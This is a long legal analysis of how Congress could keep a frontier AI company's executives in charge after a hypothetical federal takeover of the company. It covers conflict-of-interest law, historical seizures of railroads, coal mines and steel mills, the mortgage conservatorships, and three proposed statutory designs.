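The third power, allocating scarce computing capacity to outside firms, is the one closest to the dispute over railway track. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* gives the example of three carmakers. Congress lets company A regulate B and C, and A uses that power to make them supply it with valuable inputs on favourable terms. For AI developers, the valuable input is computing time. When Justice Kennedy asked about a situation much like the carmakers' during the Amtrak argument, the government's lawyer seemed to accept that it would raise constitutional problems.

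Larkfield's one good answer is that it owns its data centres, whereas Amtrak wanted to use tracks that belonged to the freight railroads. A company that declines to rent its own machines to a competitor is not usually regulating anyone. How strong this answer is depends on what the statute says.

Suppose first that Larkfield may rent its spare capacity to customers of its choice. Turning away a rival is then an ordinary business decision. The rival has lost a potential supplier, but Larkfield has not used federal power against it.

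Now suppose the statute reserves 30 percent of Larkfield's processors for outsiders and directs the executives to rank applicants by public benefit. The executives would then be applying a federal standard to other companies, one of which may be trying to build a better model than Larkfield's. The government could still argue that a rejected developer had lost nothing the Constitution protects. The Due Process Clause covers life, liberty and property, and courts generally treat a government benefit as property only if the law entitles someone to it. A developer would have a strong claim if the statute guaranteed capacity to every applicant who met certain conditions, but a much weaker one if the statute provided only that Larkfield "may" grant it.

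The executives' position would be hardest to defend if Congress pooled all the country's large data centres and let Larkfield divide up the computing time. The executives could then take away a competitor's own processors. That would be regulation in Brown's sense, and more direct than anything Amtrak did to the railroads.

### A 2 percent holding

Some invented figures show how large the conflict could be. Suppose Larkfield is worth $500 billion and its chief executive owns 2 percent, or $10 billion. A rival asks for 20,000 processors to finish training a model. If refusing would delay the rival by several months and raise Larkfield's value by 1 percent, the company would gain $5 billion and the chief executive's stake would gain $100 million.

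Lower-ranking employees would have conflicts of interest too. An engineering manager with 0.01 percent of the company would hold $50 million in stock and gain $500,000 from the same refusal.

The answer changes considerably if the government buys out every shareholder for a fixed sum at the takeover. The chief executive then receives her $10 billion in cash and gains nothing if Larkfield's value later rises. Even a lawsuit over the price should not recreate her conflict of interest, because courts generally value property as of the date the government took it.

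A buyout would not remove the executives' conflict of interest if part of the price depended on Larkfield's later performance, or if they kept stock options or bonuses tied to its profits. Brown treated the pay incentive for Amtrak's officers as evidence of self-interest, even though they did not own the railway. An executive who put her $10 billion into a chip supplier or another AI developer would have a different conflict.

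A buyout would not remove the company's own interest in beating its competitors. If the statute required a government-owned Larkfield to maximise revenue, Larkfield would be in Amtrak's position even if its managers held no shares. Congress would also have to change that requirement or keep Larkfield out of decisions about its rivals.

Some forms of takeover do not change who owns the shares. In a conservatorship, shareholders usually keep their stock, and after a six-month seizure they expect to get their company back. In either case, a chief executive would have the same $100 million financial incentive to refuse the rival as she had before the takeover.

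### The criminal law on conflicts of interest

If Larkfield's executives became federal employees, they would also have to obey criminal conflict-of-interest statutes. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch officer or employee to take part, personally and substantially, in a particular matter that she knows will affect her financial interests. Those include the interests of her spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organisation that employs her or has her as a director. A "particular matter" can be one company's application or a rule for a small, identifiable industry such as frontier AI. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she broke the law wilfully.

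Section 208 covers recommendations and advice as well as final decisions. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the safest arrangement is for a Larkfield executive to recommend a fine and an official to impose it. But if the executive has become a federal employee and still owns her shares, recommending the fine could be a crime under Section 208.

Selling the shares might not be enough. If Larkfield stayed private and kept employing the chief executive while she held a federal post, the company's interests would still count as hers. She would have to leave Larkfield, stay out of every matter that affected it, or obtain a waiver.

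Section 209 bars federal employees from accepting a salary from anyone but the government for their government work. Larkfield could pay its chief executive for managing the laboratory but not for deciding which rivals received computing time, and it would be difficult to separate the hours she spent on each job. The section does not apply to people who serve the government without pay, or to "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, but Section 208 applies to both groups.

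Neither section covers a manager who remains a private employee. Congress can decide which ordinary statutes apply to a corporation it controls, so it could also exempt the staff of a government-owned Larkfield from both. The exemption would protect them from prosecution, but rivals could still bring a due process claim.

#### Waivers

The official who appoints a federal employee can waive section 208 in advance. The employee must first disclose the financial interest in full, and the official must find that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Special government employees on federal advisory committees can get a different waiver if the need for their services outweighs the possible conflict. Regulations also exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies.

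In 2025 the White House granted such waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, so that he could work on policy in both fields. It reasoned that he had sold, or was selling, most of the affected investments and that the rest were not substantial enough to compromise his work.

That reasoning would not apply to Larkfield's chief executive if she kept her shares. Her $10 billion stake would probably be most of her wealth, and no official could credibly call it insubstantial. Even a valid waiver would only remove the threat of prosecution. The right to an impartial decision belongs to the rival, so the Commerce Secretary cannot waive it.

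### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act

Section 710(b) of the Defense Production Act, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the President employ business people without pay to carry out the Act if they are "persons of outstanding experience and ability." They usually keep their private jobs, and the agency must publish the name of each appointee's employer.

Most of these appointments must be advisory. An agency may put an unpaid executive in another kind of post only if the job requires exceptional experience that the agency cannot get from a full-time, salaried employee. Even then, she may not make policy decisions and may only advise the salaried officials who do. The head of the agency must certify in writing that the appointment is necessary and that nobody suitable would take the job full time. The appointee must also file a financial disclosure report, which may be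 confidential.

The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10182* shows that President Truman exempted these executives from certain conflict-of-interest statutes soon after Congress passed the Act in 1950. In 1955 Congress tightened the rules on appointing them, and in 2009 it repealed the exemptions. Since then they have had to comply with section 208 like other federal employees.

The provision lapses unless Congress renews it, but it appears to have been in force in early December 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that the President signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September that funds federal agencies until 11 December and extends many other programmes. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft (2026) included an extension of the Defense Production Act, and a trade association's summary of the bill, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding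 Bill Through December 11*, also lists the Act. The administration was still using the Act in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Several other extensions in the Senate draft end on 11 December, so the Act may soon need another renewal.

Under section 710(b), Larkfield's chief executive could tell Commerce how many processors a military project needed, as long as the answer did not affect Larkfield's finances. She could not set the policy for allocating capacity. She might argue that deciding a single application was not setting policy, but if the applicant was a competitor, section 208 would bar her from the decision anyway.

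The Act also lets companies advise the government without their staff becoming federal employees. Trump invoked its section on voluntary agreements in June 2026 to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A defence official said he wanted companies from across the industry to discuss supply problems together and offer advice. A similar group of AI developers could advise on computing needs, with Larkfield as one of several members.

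### Selling, stepping aside or getting consent

Divestiture, the sale of the executives' shares, is the most complete remedy for their personal interest, but also the most likely to drive them away. Founders might refuse to sell, or might sell and then leave because they are rich enough not to need the job. Divestiture also doesn't remove the company's own interest if it still competes, as the Amtrak ruling shows.

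Recusal lets an executive keep her shares but stay out of decisions that affect them. It suits an occasional conflict, such as a fine against a firm in which her husband has invested. It works badly for allocating scarce computing capacity. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 processors to allocate next month, a hospital asks for 4,000 and a rival asks for 8,000. The chief executive recuses herself from the rival's application but approves the hospital's in full. Only 6,000 processors remain, so the rival can get at most three-quarters of what it asked for, even though she never looked at its application. To avoid the conflict, she would have to stay out of the whole allocation. Her deputies could not easily replace her, because they own shares too.

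Requiring a neutral body's consent, as the D.C. Circuit did for Amtrak, would let the executives keep both their shares and a role. They could report how much capacity was available and recommend how to divide it, but no allocation would take effect until a public agency agreed. They should remain private employees, because section 208 would apply to their recommendations if they joined the government. This remedy is also the easiest to reconcile with the private nondelegation doctrine, which likewise favours prior approval.

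Its weak point is the choice of agency. If Commerce ran Larkfield, a rejected developer could say that the department wanted Larkfield to win as much as the executives did. The objection would be stronger if the government owned 60 percent of the shares, because a 1 percent rise in the company's value would then be worth $3 billion to the government. Millett's opinion suggests that courts will not presume bias merely because two bodies belong to the same branch of government, but the railway agency in her case was not responsible for Amtrak's profits. Congress could avoid the argument by giving the decision to a department with no part in running the company, such as the Energy Department, which already allocates time on its own supercomputers to outside researchers.

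## What was the legal position of managers left in charge of seized companies?

Between 1917 and 1952 the federal government seized railroads, coal mines and steel mills, and each time it relied on people who already ran them. Larkfield's executives would be in a similar position after a physical seizure. The table compares the terms the earlier managers worked under.

| | Railroads, 1918 | Coal mines, 1946 | Steel mills, 1952 |
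|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the manager orders? | The Director General of Railroads, through regional directors | The Coal Mines Administrator | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Who could dismiss the manager? | The Director General, who appointed him | The Administrator, at his discretion | Presumably the Secretary |
| Whose money was at risk? | Mostly the government's | Mostly the company's | Unclear, though company funds paid the bills |
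| Did managers have power over other companies? | Regional directors did | No | No |

### Railroad managers who had to choose

President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads on 28 December 1917, under a 1916 statute that let him take over transport systems in wartime. He made his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, Director General of Railroads. Wilson's proclamation, reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), left the railroads' boards and officers to run the trains in the companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

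McAdoo soon put experienced railroad executives in charge of large regions. In February 1918 he told these regional directors to treat all the railroads as a single system, even if a company lost traffic. They could reroute freight and move locomotives between railroads. But he kept "policies of a public character" for himself, including any substantial cut in passenger services. He explained that the public would not be satisfied if railroad managers decided these matters, however disinterested they tried to be. He also warned that workers might suspect the managers of wanting government control to fail.

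In May, according to *Rail Presidents Removed*, a newspaper report of the time, McAdoo relieved every railroad president of active duty and announced that a "federal manager" would run each railroad and answer to a regional director instead of the company's board. He meant to choose these managers from the railroad's own operating officers as far as he could, so in many cases the same people would stay in charge.

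To run the seized railroads, regional directors and federal managers had to give up any post they held as an officer or director of a railroad company. McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918) explains that "no man can serve two masters." The officers who remained with the companies looked after the shareholders and creditors and had no part in running the trains. Before McAdoo adopted this rule, his instructions had not barred a regional director from holding office in one railroad while sending another's locomotives elsewhere.

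As McAdoo described it, the rule covered company posts, not shares. But a manager who kept his stock had less to gain from it than Larkfield's executives would from theirs, because the Federal Control Act of March 1918 let the government guarantee the owners a fixed annual income, up to the railroad's average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. Suppose that average was $10 million and the government guaranteed all of it. The government would keep the extra $3 million if the railroad earned $13 million in a year of federal control, and would make up the $4 million shortfall if it earned only $6 million. The manager's shares might still gain value if he protected the railroad's best traffic until the owners got the railroad back.

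The Act also made the railroads' operating revenue federal property but left the money in the custody of the same officers. Anyone in railroad service who embezzled it could face the same criminal charges as a person in "the regular service of the United States". Congress would have had little need for this provision if everyone had agreed that railroad staff were already regular federal employees.

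### Coal company presidents as operating managers

The coal seizures kept managers much closer to their companies. During a strike in May 1946, President Truman ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the affected mines and to let the existing managers carry on as far as possible. The Secretary made the president of each company "operating manager for the United States". The regulations governing these managers dated from a 1943 seizure and applied in 1946 with minor changes. They appear in the United States Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, a later dispute over a small Tennessee mine.

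An operating manager took orders from the Coal Mines Administrator, a federal official. He remained an officer of his company and acted as its agent in anything he could have done without the seizure. If the company normally required its board to approve a decision, he still had to ask the board. If the board refused, he could go ahead only if the Administrator ordered it. The company could ask for a different operating manager and nominate one of its own people.

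The regulations gave him almost no power to act for the government outside the mine. He could not commit federal money or sue on the government's behalf without a specific order. The regulations also provided that his designation did not make him a federal officer or employee under the statutes on government personnel.

Frank Garland, the president of the Pewee Coal Company, owned 30 percent of its stock. He ran its mine for the government from May 1946 to June 1947, as he had during earlier seizures. Officials largely left him alone, except that they made him fly the American flag, post a notice of government possession, and follow an agreement on pay and benefits that the government had reached with the miners' union.

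Garland's letters from 1943 show the limits of his authority. He wanted to fine miners $1 for each day they had been on strike, which he thought their contract allowed, and he asked Washington for instructions. The Deputy Administrator told him not to fine them for the strike that had just ended, but to enforce the contract's penalties strictly in future. Garland also asked for about $5,000 to cover the payroll and other bills, but the government sent him nothing.

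#### Whose employees were the miners?

Later in 1946 the government got a court order to prevent another national coal strike, and the union defied it. The union relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which restricts court orders against strikes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover disputes between the government and its own employees, and that the miners were government employees for the purposes of the case. The Court treated them as government employees even though private managers ran the mines and the regulations kept profits and losses off the government's books. It considered the seizure and operation of the mines a sovereign function.

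If officials seized Larkfield's laboratory for six months and ran it in the government's name, the company would probably remain private under *Lebron*, the Amtrak case. But *United Mine Workers* suggests that the laboratory's work could still count as the government's own, even if every manager stayed on the company's payroll. Researchers might then be federal employees for one purpose and Larkfield's employees for another.

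#### Who paid for the losses?

In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court considered whether the government owed Pewee compensation for seizing its mine from May to October 1943, when the company lost $36,128.96. Justice Hugo Black noted that the government had made mine officials agree to act as its agents and put up signs reading "United States Property!" He rejected any suggestion that the seizure was a sham. The government had taken the mine, so the Fifth Amendment required it to pay just compensation.

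The justices agreed that there had been a taking but not on how much the government owed. Black, writing for four of them, thought the government should normally receive the profits and bear the losses of a business it takes over, as any owner would. Four others would have awarded the company nothing. A fifth vote for the company created a majority for a much smaller sum, $2,241.26, the cost of obeying the government's orders.

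The Court of Claims later applied that narrower rule to the 1946 seizure. Pewee lost $64,298.02 during the seizure, when a fire closed the mine for about five months. The government had to pay only the $3,065.48 that its orders on vacation pay, welfare and retirement benefits had cost the company.

Suppose Larkfield loses $900 million during a six-month seizure, and $200 million of that results from a Commerce Department order to reserve computers for hospitals. The government would owe $200 million under the Court of Claims' approach. On Black's view, it would owe all $900 million unless the company had agreed otherwise.

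Who takes the profits and losses also affects the executives' conflict of interest. If the government does, a chief executive who owns shares has less to gain during the seizure, but she still benefits from anything that makes the company more valuable afterwards.

### Steel executives under Executive Order 10340

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over dozens of steel companies whose workers were about to strike. Section 4 of the order (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10340*, 1952) provided that the companies' managements "shall continue their functions" unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Managers could still collect and spend money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends. The Secretary would set workers' pay and conditions.

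The order did not mention dismissing managers, but the Secretary could end their functions, so he could presumably have replaced them. It also did not settle who would bear the companies' losses. It gave steel executives no power of their own over competitors or customers.

The order could still have caused legal problems, because it let the Secretary act through any private person he chose and delegate his functions. He might have asked the head of one steel company to set wages at all the others, which would have closely resembled the scheme in *Carter Coal*.

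No court had to decide whether he could do that, because the Supreme Court ended the seizure within two months. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised Truman to take the mills, and the result would have been the same if he had replaced every steel executive with a civil servant. *Youngstown* is therefore a strong precedent against seizing Larkfield without a statute, but it gives almost no guidance on who may run the company once Congress has approved a seizure.

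### How far do the precedents go?

The railroad and coal seizures are good evidence that a company's own people may run its operations under a federal official. Congress authorised both, and the Supreme Court examined the coal arrangement twice without objecting to the managers' role. The government later used a similar arrangement at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Coal managers also sold what their mines produced, which gives some support for letting Larkfield's executives release ordinary products as well as operate the laboratory.

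It is weaker evidence about appointments. The Court did not decide in either coal case whether an operating manager was an officer of the United States, and it did not adopt the modern "significant authority" test until *Buckley* in 1976. After *Lebron*, the regulation that kept operating managers outside the personnel statutes would not settle that question either.

Even so, an operating manager like Garland would probably not be an officer under the modern test. He had a continuing job and took orders from Washington, but he could not bind the government, sue for it or regulate other companies. Larkfield's chief executive would be in a similar position if she only ran the laboratory.

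The railroad regional directors are a harder case. They could take locomotives from one company and give them to another, so they were exercising federal power over people who had not hired them. Today a railroad that lost its locomotives could argue that the regional director was an officer and that someone with the proper authority had to appoint him. McAdoo's position might also be open to challenge, because Wilson put him in charge of the railroads by proclamation. His defenders could say that the Senate had already confirmed him as Treasury Secretary, but under *Weiss* they would also have to show that running the railroads was closely related to that job.

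The regional directors are also the nearest precedent for Larkfield's third power, especially if Congress let Larkfield's executives divide up a national pool of computing capacity. McAdoo made the directors leave their companies. He presented this as good management, not as a constitutional requirement, so it does not prove that due process demands the same of Larkfield's executives. But because he insisted on it in the middle of a world war, it weakens the argument that a government in a hurry has to let executives keep their company posts while they allocate resources among competitors.

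None of these seizures supports the fourth power, inspecting and penalising rivals. Garland's proposed fines came closest, but they were for his own workers under a contract, and they needed an official's answer.

### Could the government make the executives stay?

The government did not force anyone to become a manager in the railroad or coal seizures. McAdoo reported that many company officers joined the Railroad Administration while others chose to stay with their companies. In 1946 a letter gave each coal company president ten days to decline the role, after which the Secretary would assume that he had accepted. The letter appealed to him "as a loyal American" and did not threaten a penalty for refusing. Truman's steel order used stronger language, stating that managements "shall continue", but it did not forbid managers to resign.

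A law that barred Larkfield's chief executive from quitting would face a serious constitutional objection. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and it does not exclude highly paid people such as executives. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that in effect punished workers for quitting after they had taken an advance on their wages. The Court has upheld military conscription, so Congress might try to draft executives in a war. None of the three seizures used conscription to keep managers at work.

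The government has more power over executives who stay and refuse to cooperate. Under the Federal Control Act, anyone who knowingly disobeyed an order about the railroads, or interfered with their operation, could be fined $5,000 and imprisoned for two years. Under a similar law, the government could punish a Larkfield executive who locked officials out of the computers or secretly stopped a training run. The law would be much harder to apply to someone who handed over her passwords and left.

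A coordinated walkout would fall between the two. The order in *United Mine Workers* was directed at a union and its leaders organising a national strike, and it did not establish that an individual miner could never quit. If Larkfield's senior staff all stopped work on the same day and promised to return once Commerce withdrew an order, a court might treat this as a strike against the government, but the comparison with the miners' strike would be weak if they resigned one by one and took other jobs.

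If a coal mine manager resigned, the Administrator could appoint another officer whom the company nominated or, if the company would not cooperate, bring in an outsider. Larkfield would have fewer possible replacements. Its chief scientist might be one of a few people who understood a particular training method, and the government could not recover that knowledge by filling her post. If she had also held a federal office, her deputy could take over her laboratory work but would need a valid appointment of his own to use her federal powers.

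Even managers who stay may start to think about their next employer. In December 1918 McAdoo told Congress that he could not run the railroads well for the two years or so that the law might still allow. He thought it was "against human nature" for officers to give their full attention to their duties when they knew that private owners would soon be back in charge. He asked for either five years of federal control or a prompt return of the railroads. The same difficulty would arise in a six-month seizure of Larkfield. Its chief executive would take orders from Commerce, knowing that the old shareholders would soon decide whether to keep her.

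## How could a statute keep the executives in place lawfully?

Congress authorised the railroad and coal seizures but left officials to define most of the managers' powers by order and regulation. Leaving so much to officials would be risky for Larkfield, because its executives might do much more than mine managers did and its rivals could sue on several constitutional grounds. A safer statute would adopt one of three designs and state the main terms itself.

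In the prior-approval design, Larkfield stays private and its executives may work on all four powers. Anything they want to do to an outsider is only a recommendation until a Commerce official approves it.

In the appointment design, Congress makes Larkfield part of the government and lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the executives as inferior officers. The executives make decisions, and the Secretary, whom the Senate has confirmed, can reverse those decisions.

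In the separation design, Larkfield also stays private, but its executives only run the laboratory and propose models for release. Officials in a department with no part in running the company decide who gets computing time and which developers to inspect or penalise.

The table shows how well each power would withstand a legal challenge if the executives kept their shares and Larkfield went on competing with other developers. "Safe" means that current case law offers little support for a challenge.

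| Power | Prior approval | Appointment | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the laboratory | Safe | Contested: the criminal conflict-of-interest law would cover the executives' shares | Safe |
| Releasing models | Safe, if an official signs any safety certificate | Contested, because of the shares | Safe, if an official signs any safety certificate |
| Allocating computing capacity | Contested: Commerce might favour the company it directs | Likely invalid, at least where the law entitles rivals to a share | Safe: officials decide |
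| Inspecting and penalising rivals | Contested: executives with shares would see rivals' secrets and recommend penalties | Likely invalid: executives with shares would decide | Safe: officials decide |

A properly appointed officer is more vulnerable to a due process objection than a private adviser, because the appointment gives the chief executive the power to decide, and the objection is strongest against whoever makes the decision. If the executives sold their shares and cut their other financial ties to the company, the appointment design would be safe for operating the laboratory and releasing models. Allocation and penalties would still be contested, because Larkfield itself would be competing with the companies it regulated.

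The designs would also fare differently if the law changed. If the Supreme Court accepted the Cato Institute's argument about private directors and the Appointments Clause, the ruling would weaken the prior-approval design only slightly and the separation design not at all. If the Court instead abandoned the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress would have more freedom than either design assumes, but rivals could still object to self-interested regulators.

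### Provisions for prior approval

The Fifth Circuit's opinion on horseracing is useful to anyone drafting such a statute, because Duncan listed the powers that the FTC lacked. In plain words, a statute for Larkfield could provide:

1. Officials decide which developers to inspect, whom to charge, how much to fine them and who gets computing time. Larkfield may only advise.
2. No recommendation takes effect until a named official approves it in writing. Silence never counts as approval.
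3. The Secretary may stop, change or take over any work that Larkfield does under the statute, and the department may do the same work itself.
4. The Secretary may take any person off that work, for any reason, and may give the work to another company.
5. Larkfield pays for that work from a separate account, under a budget that the Secretary has approved.
6. Officials may read Larkfield's records, question its staff and run their own tests on its models.
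7. An executive must disclose her shares before she advises on a competitor, and no official who answers for Larkfield's commercial results may decide the matter.
8. If a court strikes down part of Larkfield's role, the rest of the statute stands and the department takes over the part that fell.

The power to replace people needs careful wording. Only the horseracing Authority's own board can remove a director, by a two-thirds vote, whereas the SEC can remove directors of FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, for cause. The fourth provision above is stronger than the SEC's power because it requires no cause, but it lets the Secretary remove an executive only from her federal work, not from her job at the company. Giving the government permanent power to choose most of Larkfield's board would go too far, because it could make the company a government entity under *Lebron*.

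The separate account serves a similar purpose by giving Commerce control over what Larkfield spends on federal work without making officials approve every research purchase. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court mentioned the FCC's approval of its private administrator's budget as one sign that the agency was in charge. The FTC also approves the horseracing Authority's budget. It approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none after publishing it for public comment, but it acted under its own rule, which a later commission could repeal. Congress should therefore write Commerce's control into the statute rather than leave it to the department's discretion.

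The last provision goes further than an ordinary severability clause, which is only a request that a court leave the valid parts of a statute in force. The Fifth Circuit's ruling could leave national racing rules without a clear federal enforcer, because in Duncan's reading the FTC cannot take the Authority's place. A Larkfield statute should avoid that gap by giving the department the same powers from the start.

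In the Sixth Circuit, Oklahoma did not argue that the other enforcement provisions must also be struck down if the provision on lawsuits was invalid. A future challenger might well make that argument against Larkfield, and a clear severability clause would help the government answer it.

### Provisions for appointment and separation

The appointment design needs fewer rules about approval and more about the office. Congress would create the post of laboratory director, list its powers, and let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and dismiss her at will. The Secretary could review any of the director's decisions without waiting for an appeal, and could suspend the decision during the review. Because the director could act before the Secretary reviews a decision, the statute should also define unsafe practices, set a maximum fine, and set criteria for ranking applications for computing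 time.

Money and records would be easy to control, since Congress would fund the laboratory and the government would own its files. Conflicts of interest would be much harder to control. Even if the executives sold their shares before taking office, a rival could cite the D.C. Circuit's statement that a body must either compete or regulate. The best fix would be to move allocation and penalties to another department, and the executives would then have little reason to hold federal office.

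Congress should also plan for a defect in the director's appointment. It could let the Secretary ratify decisions the director had already made, which would help with routine contracts. Ratification might not preserve a fine, because the investment adviser in *Lucia* won a new hearing before a different official.

The mortgage conservatorships are a working model of the separation design. According to an audit by the FHFA's inspector general, *FHFA Followed Its Guidance When Making Conservatorship Decisions But Needs to Improve* (FHFA-OIG, 2023), the agency lets the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac perform certain functions but keeps control through orders, directives and a process set out in a Letter of Instruction. An FHFA-OIG white paper (2018) adds that the agency keeps some significant decisions for itself and can revoke the companies' delegated authority at any time. The agency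 also remains ultimately responsible for what the companies do with that authority.

A statute that followed this pattern would let Larkfield's chief executive run the laboratory except for a short list of reserved matters. The list might include selling a data centre, moving a model's weights abroad and releasing any model that failed a specified safety test. Commerce could overrule her other decisions, replace her, inspect the company's records and approve its total budget.

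The Energy Department, or another department outside Larkfield's management, would hold every power over outsiders. Larkfield's engineers would have to answer the department's factual questions, such as how many processors would be free next month, but could not recommend for or against a named competitor. The department would share their answers with the applicants, who could dispute them. Larkfield would need the same safety licence as everyone else and would apply on the same terms.

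A severability clause matters less here because officials already hold the powers that a court is most likely to take away from private executives. However, the government loses the executives' advice on rivals. Larkfield's chief scientist might see at once that a competitor's safety test was worthless, but the officials reviewing that test could not ask her opinion, though they could ask her how such tests work in general.

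### Why regulations would not be enough

Congress could instead write a short statute and let the Commerce Department write the safeguards. Such a statute would probably survive a facial challenge in the Sixth Circuit but not in the Fifth.

Duncan cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against President Biden's student loan cancellation to support his view that an agency cannot give itself a veto by rule. That decision held that permission to "modify" a statutory scheme does not allow basic changes to it. Duncan also refused to treat Congress's silence about FTC approval as a gap the agency could fill.

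The wording of one sentence could therefore decide the case. Suppose the statute provides that "Larkfield may inspect any frontier developer", and Commerce later issues a rule requiring its approval for each inspection. On Duncan's reasoning, the rule is invalid because it rewrites the statute, and without the rule the statute is unconstitutional. Congress could avoid both problems by adding "when the Secretary has approved the inspection in writing" to the sentence.

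Congress would have good reason to require the approvals by statute even if the Supreme Court sided with the Sixth Circuit. If only a regulation required them, a Secretary who found them tiresome could repeal it. A rival based in Texas could also sue there, so a law that satisfied only the more lenient Sixth Circuit would be vulnerable as soon as it passed.

Technical details, such as the form of a safety report or the tests a new model must pass, would still belong in regulations because they will change faster than Congress can legislate. The statute should let Commerce add to the safeguards but not waive them.

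### What an executive order could not supply

A president could adopt a few of these safeguards without Congress by ordering officials to record their reasons, consult the government's own scientists and disregard advice from executives with a financial interest.

The President might also gain considerable control over computing capacity without any company changing owners. The Defense Production Act lets him control the distribution of materials, services and facilities that are essential to national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use this power to take up the computing resources needed for frontier training, which would in effect prevent private companies from doing it.

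But an executive order alone could not:

- authorise a seizure like the one the Supreme Court stopped in *Youngstown*;
- provide money that Congress had not appropriated to buy the company or compensate its owners;
- create a new federal office for the chief executive, or give the Secretary power to appoint her to it;
- make rival developers admit inspectors or pay fines that no statute authorises;
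- exempt the executives from the criminal conflict-of-interest laws;
- let a department share its legal powers with outsiders when Congress has not allowed it.

Recent orders on AI show how limited the tool is. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to The Cairo Review, Trump's order of June 2026 rejected compulsory licensing. It set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a model before release. Developers may well let federal scientists test their models, but few would volunteer to let Larkfield's executives do it.

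### Officials who cannot check the work

Prior approval is weakest when officials depend on the executives to explain what they are approving. Suppose Larkfield recommends a $2 million fine because a rival's safeguards failed under a new kind of attack. Larkfield's scientists devised the attack, ran the test and wrote the report. If nobody at Commerce can repeat the test, the official in charge can only approve the fine on trust or do nothing.

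Under *Consumers' Research*, her approval would probably satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine anyway. But Kagan's innocent explanations for the FCC's record of agreement fit Larkfield badly. Officials could settle differences with the executives in private only if they knew enough to disagree, and the executives would have a lot to judge however detailed the rules were.

The rival would have other, better arguments. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside a decision that an agency cannot reasonably explain. A court might set aside a fine if the file contained only Larkfield's report and a signature. The rival could also argue that the self-interested executives had actually made the decision, which would strengthen its due process claim.

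#### Evidence from mortgages and aircraft

The FHFA returned most of its authority to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in November 2008, two months after taking them over. According to an inspector general's audit reported in CU Times' *Audit Recommends FHFA Tighten the Regulator Reins on Fannie and Freddie* (2012), the agency then failed to require its approval for some very large decisions. One Fannie Mae programme transferred the right to service more than 700,000 mortgages, worth over $130 billion, without needing the FHFA's consent.

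Even when the companies needed the FHFA's approval, they sometimes acted without it. The FHFA's inspector general found that over three years Fannie Mae took more than 4,500 actions to raise its limits on counterparty risk, the danger that a business partner will fail to pay, without first getting the conservator's approval. Freddie Mac, under the same conservator, had a process for requesting approval. The inspector general also found that the FHFA had no formal way to verify that the companies obeyed its decisions and relied partly on informal conversations.

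Similar lapses occurred inside the agency years later. In 2021 the FHFA assigned 12 officials to review a draft financial filing from each company. FHFA-OIG found that five of the 12 reviewers for Fannie Mae and six of the 12 for Freddie Mac had not signed off before the Director gave approval.

The FHFA had not made clear which decisions it wanted to see, and it did not check whether it was seeing them. Technical ignorance probably had little to do with these failures, since the agency understood mortgages. Larkfield's supervisors could make the same mistakes and also struggle to understand the technology.

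Aircraft certification is a closer comparison. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and critics told Good Morning America that the delegation had created a conflict of interest at the company. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, complained that the aircraft had been "compliant and not safe".

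The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says the committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) notes that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. This finding is especially relevant to Larkfield because the agency had people who disagreed with the company but could not prevail.

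#### Staff, evaluators and records

Congress could give Commerce its own technical staff. Suppose Larkfield sends the department 40 recommendations a month and each takes an engineer 30 hours to check. Checking them all would take 1,200 hours, which is more than seven engineers could do working 160 hours each. With only two engineers, the department could properly check about ten recommendations and would have to accept the other 30 largely on trust. Congress should therefore either fund enough staff or require approval for fewer decisions.

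Hiring them would be difficult. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory who writes under the name jhallard, suggests that an AI researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. But the department would only need people who could repeat a test and notice when the result did not support the conclusion, and they are less rare than people who could build Larkfield's next model. The government already has a small body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that evaluates models with the companies' cooperation.

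The 737 MAX case suggests that these engineers would also need protection. The statute could let them send a written objection directly to the Secretary, who would have to answer it before approving the recommendation.

Outside evaluators could supply knowledge the department lacked. A university team might rerun Larkfield's attack on the rival's model and report whether it worked. The team would only advise, so using it would raise no new private nondelegation problem. But its members might have worked for one developer or hope to work for another, so the conflict rules should cover them too. They would also need direct access to the models, because an evaluator who sees only the results Larkfield chooses to share depends on Larkfield almost as much as the official does.

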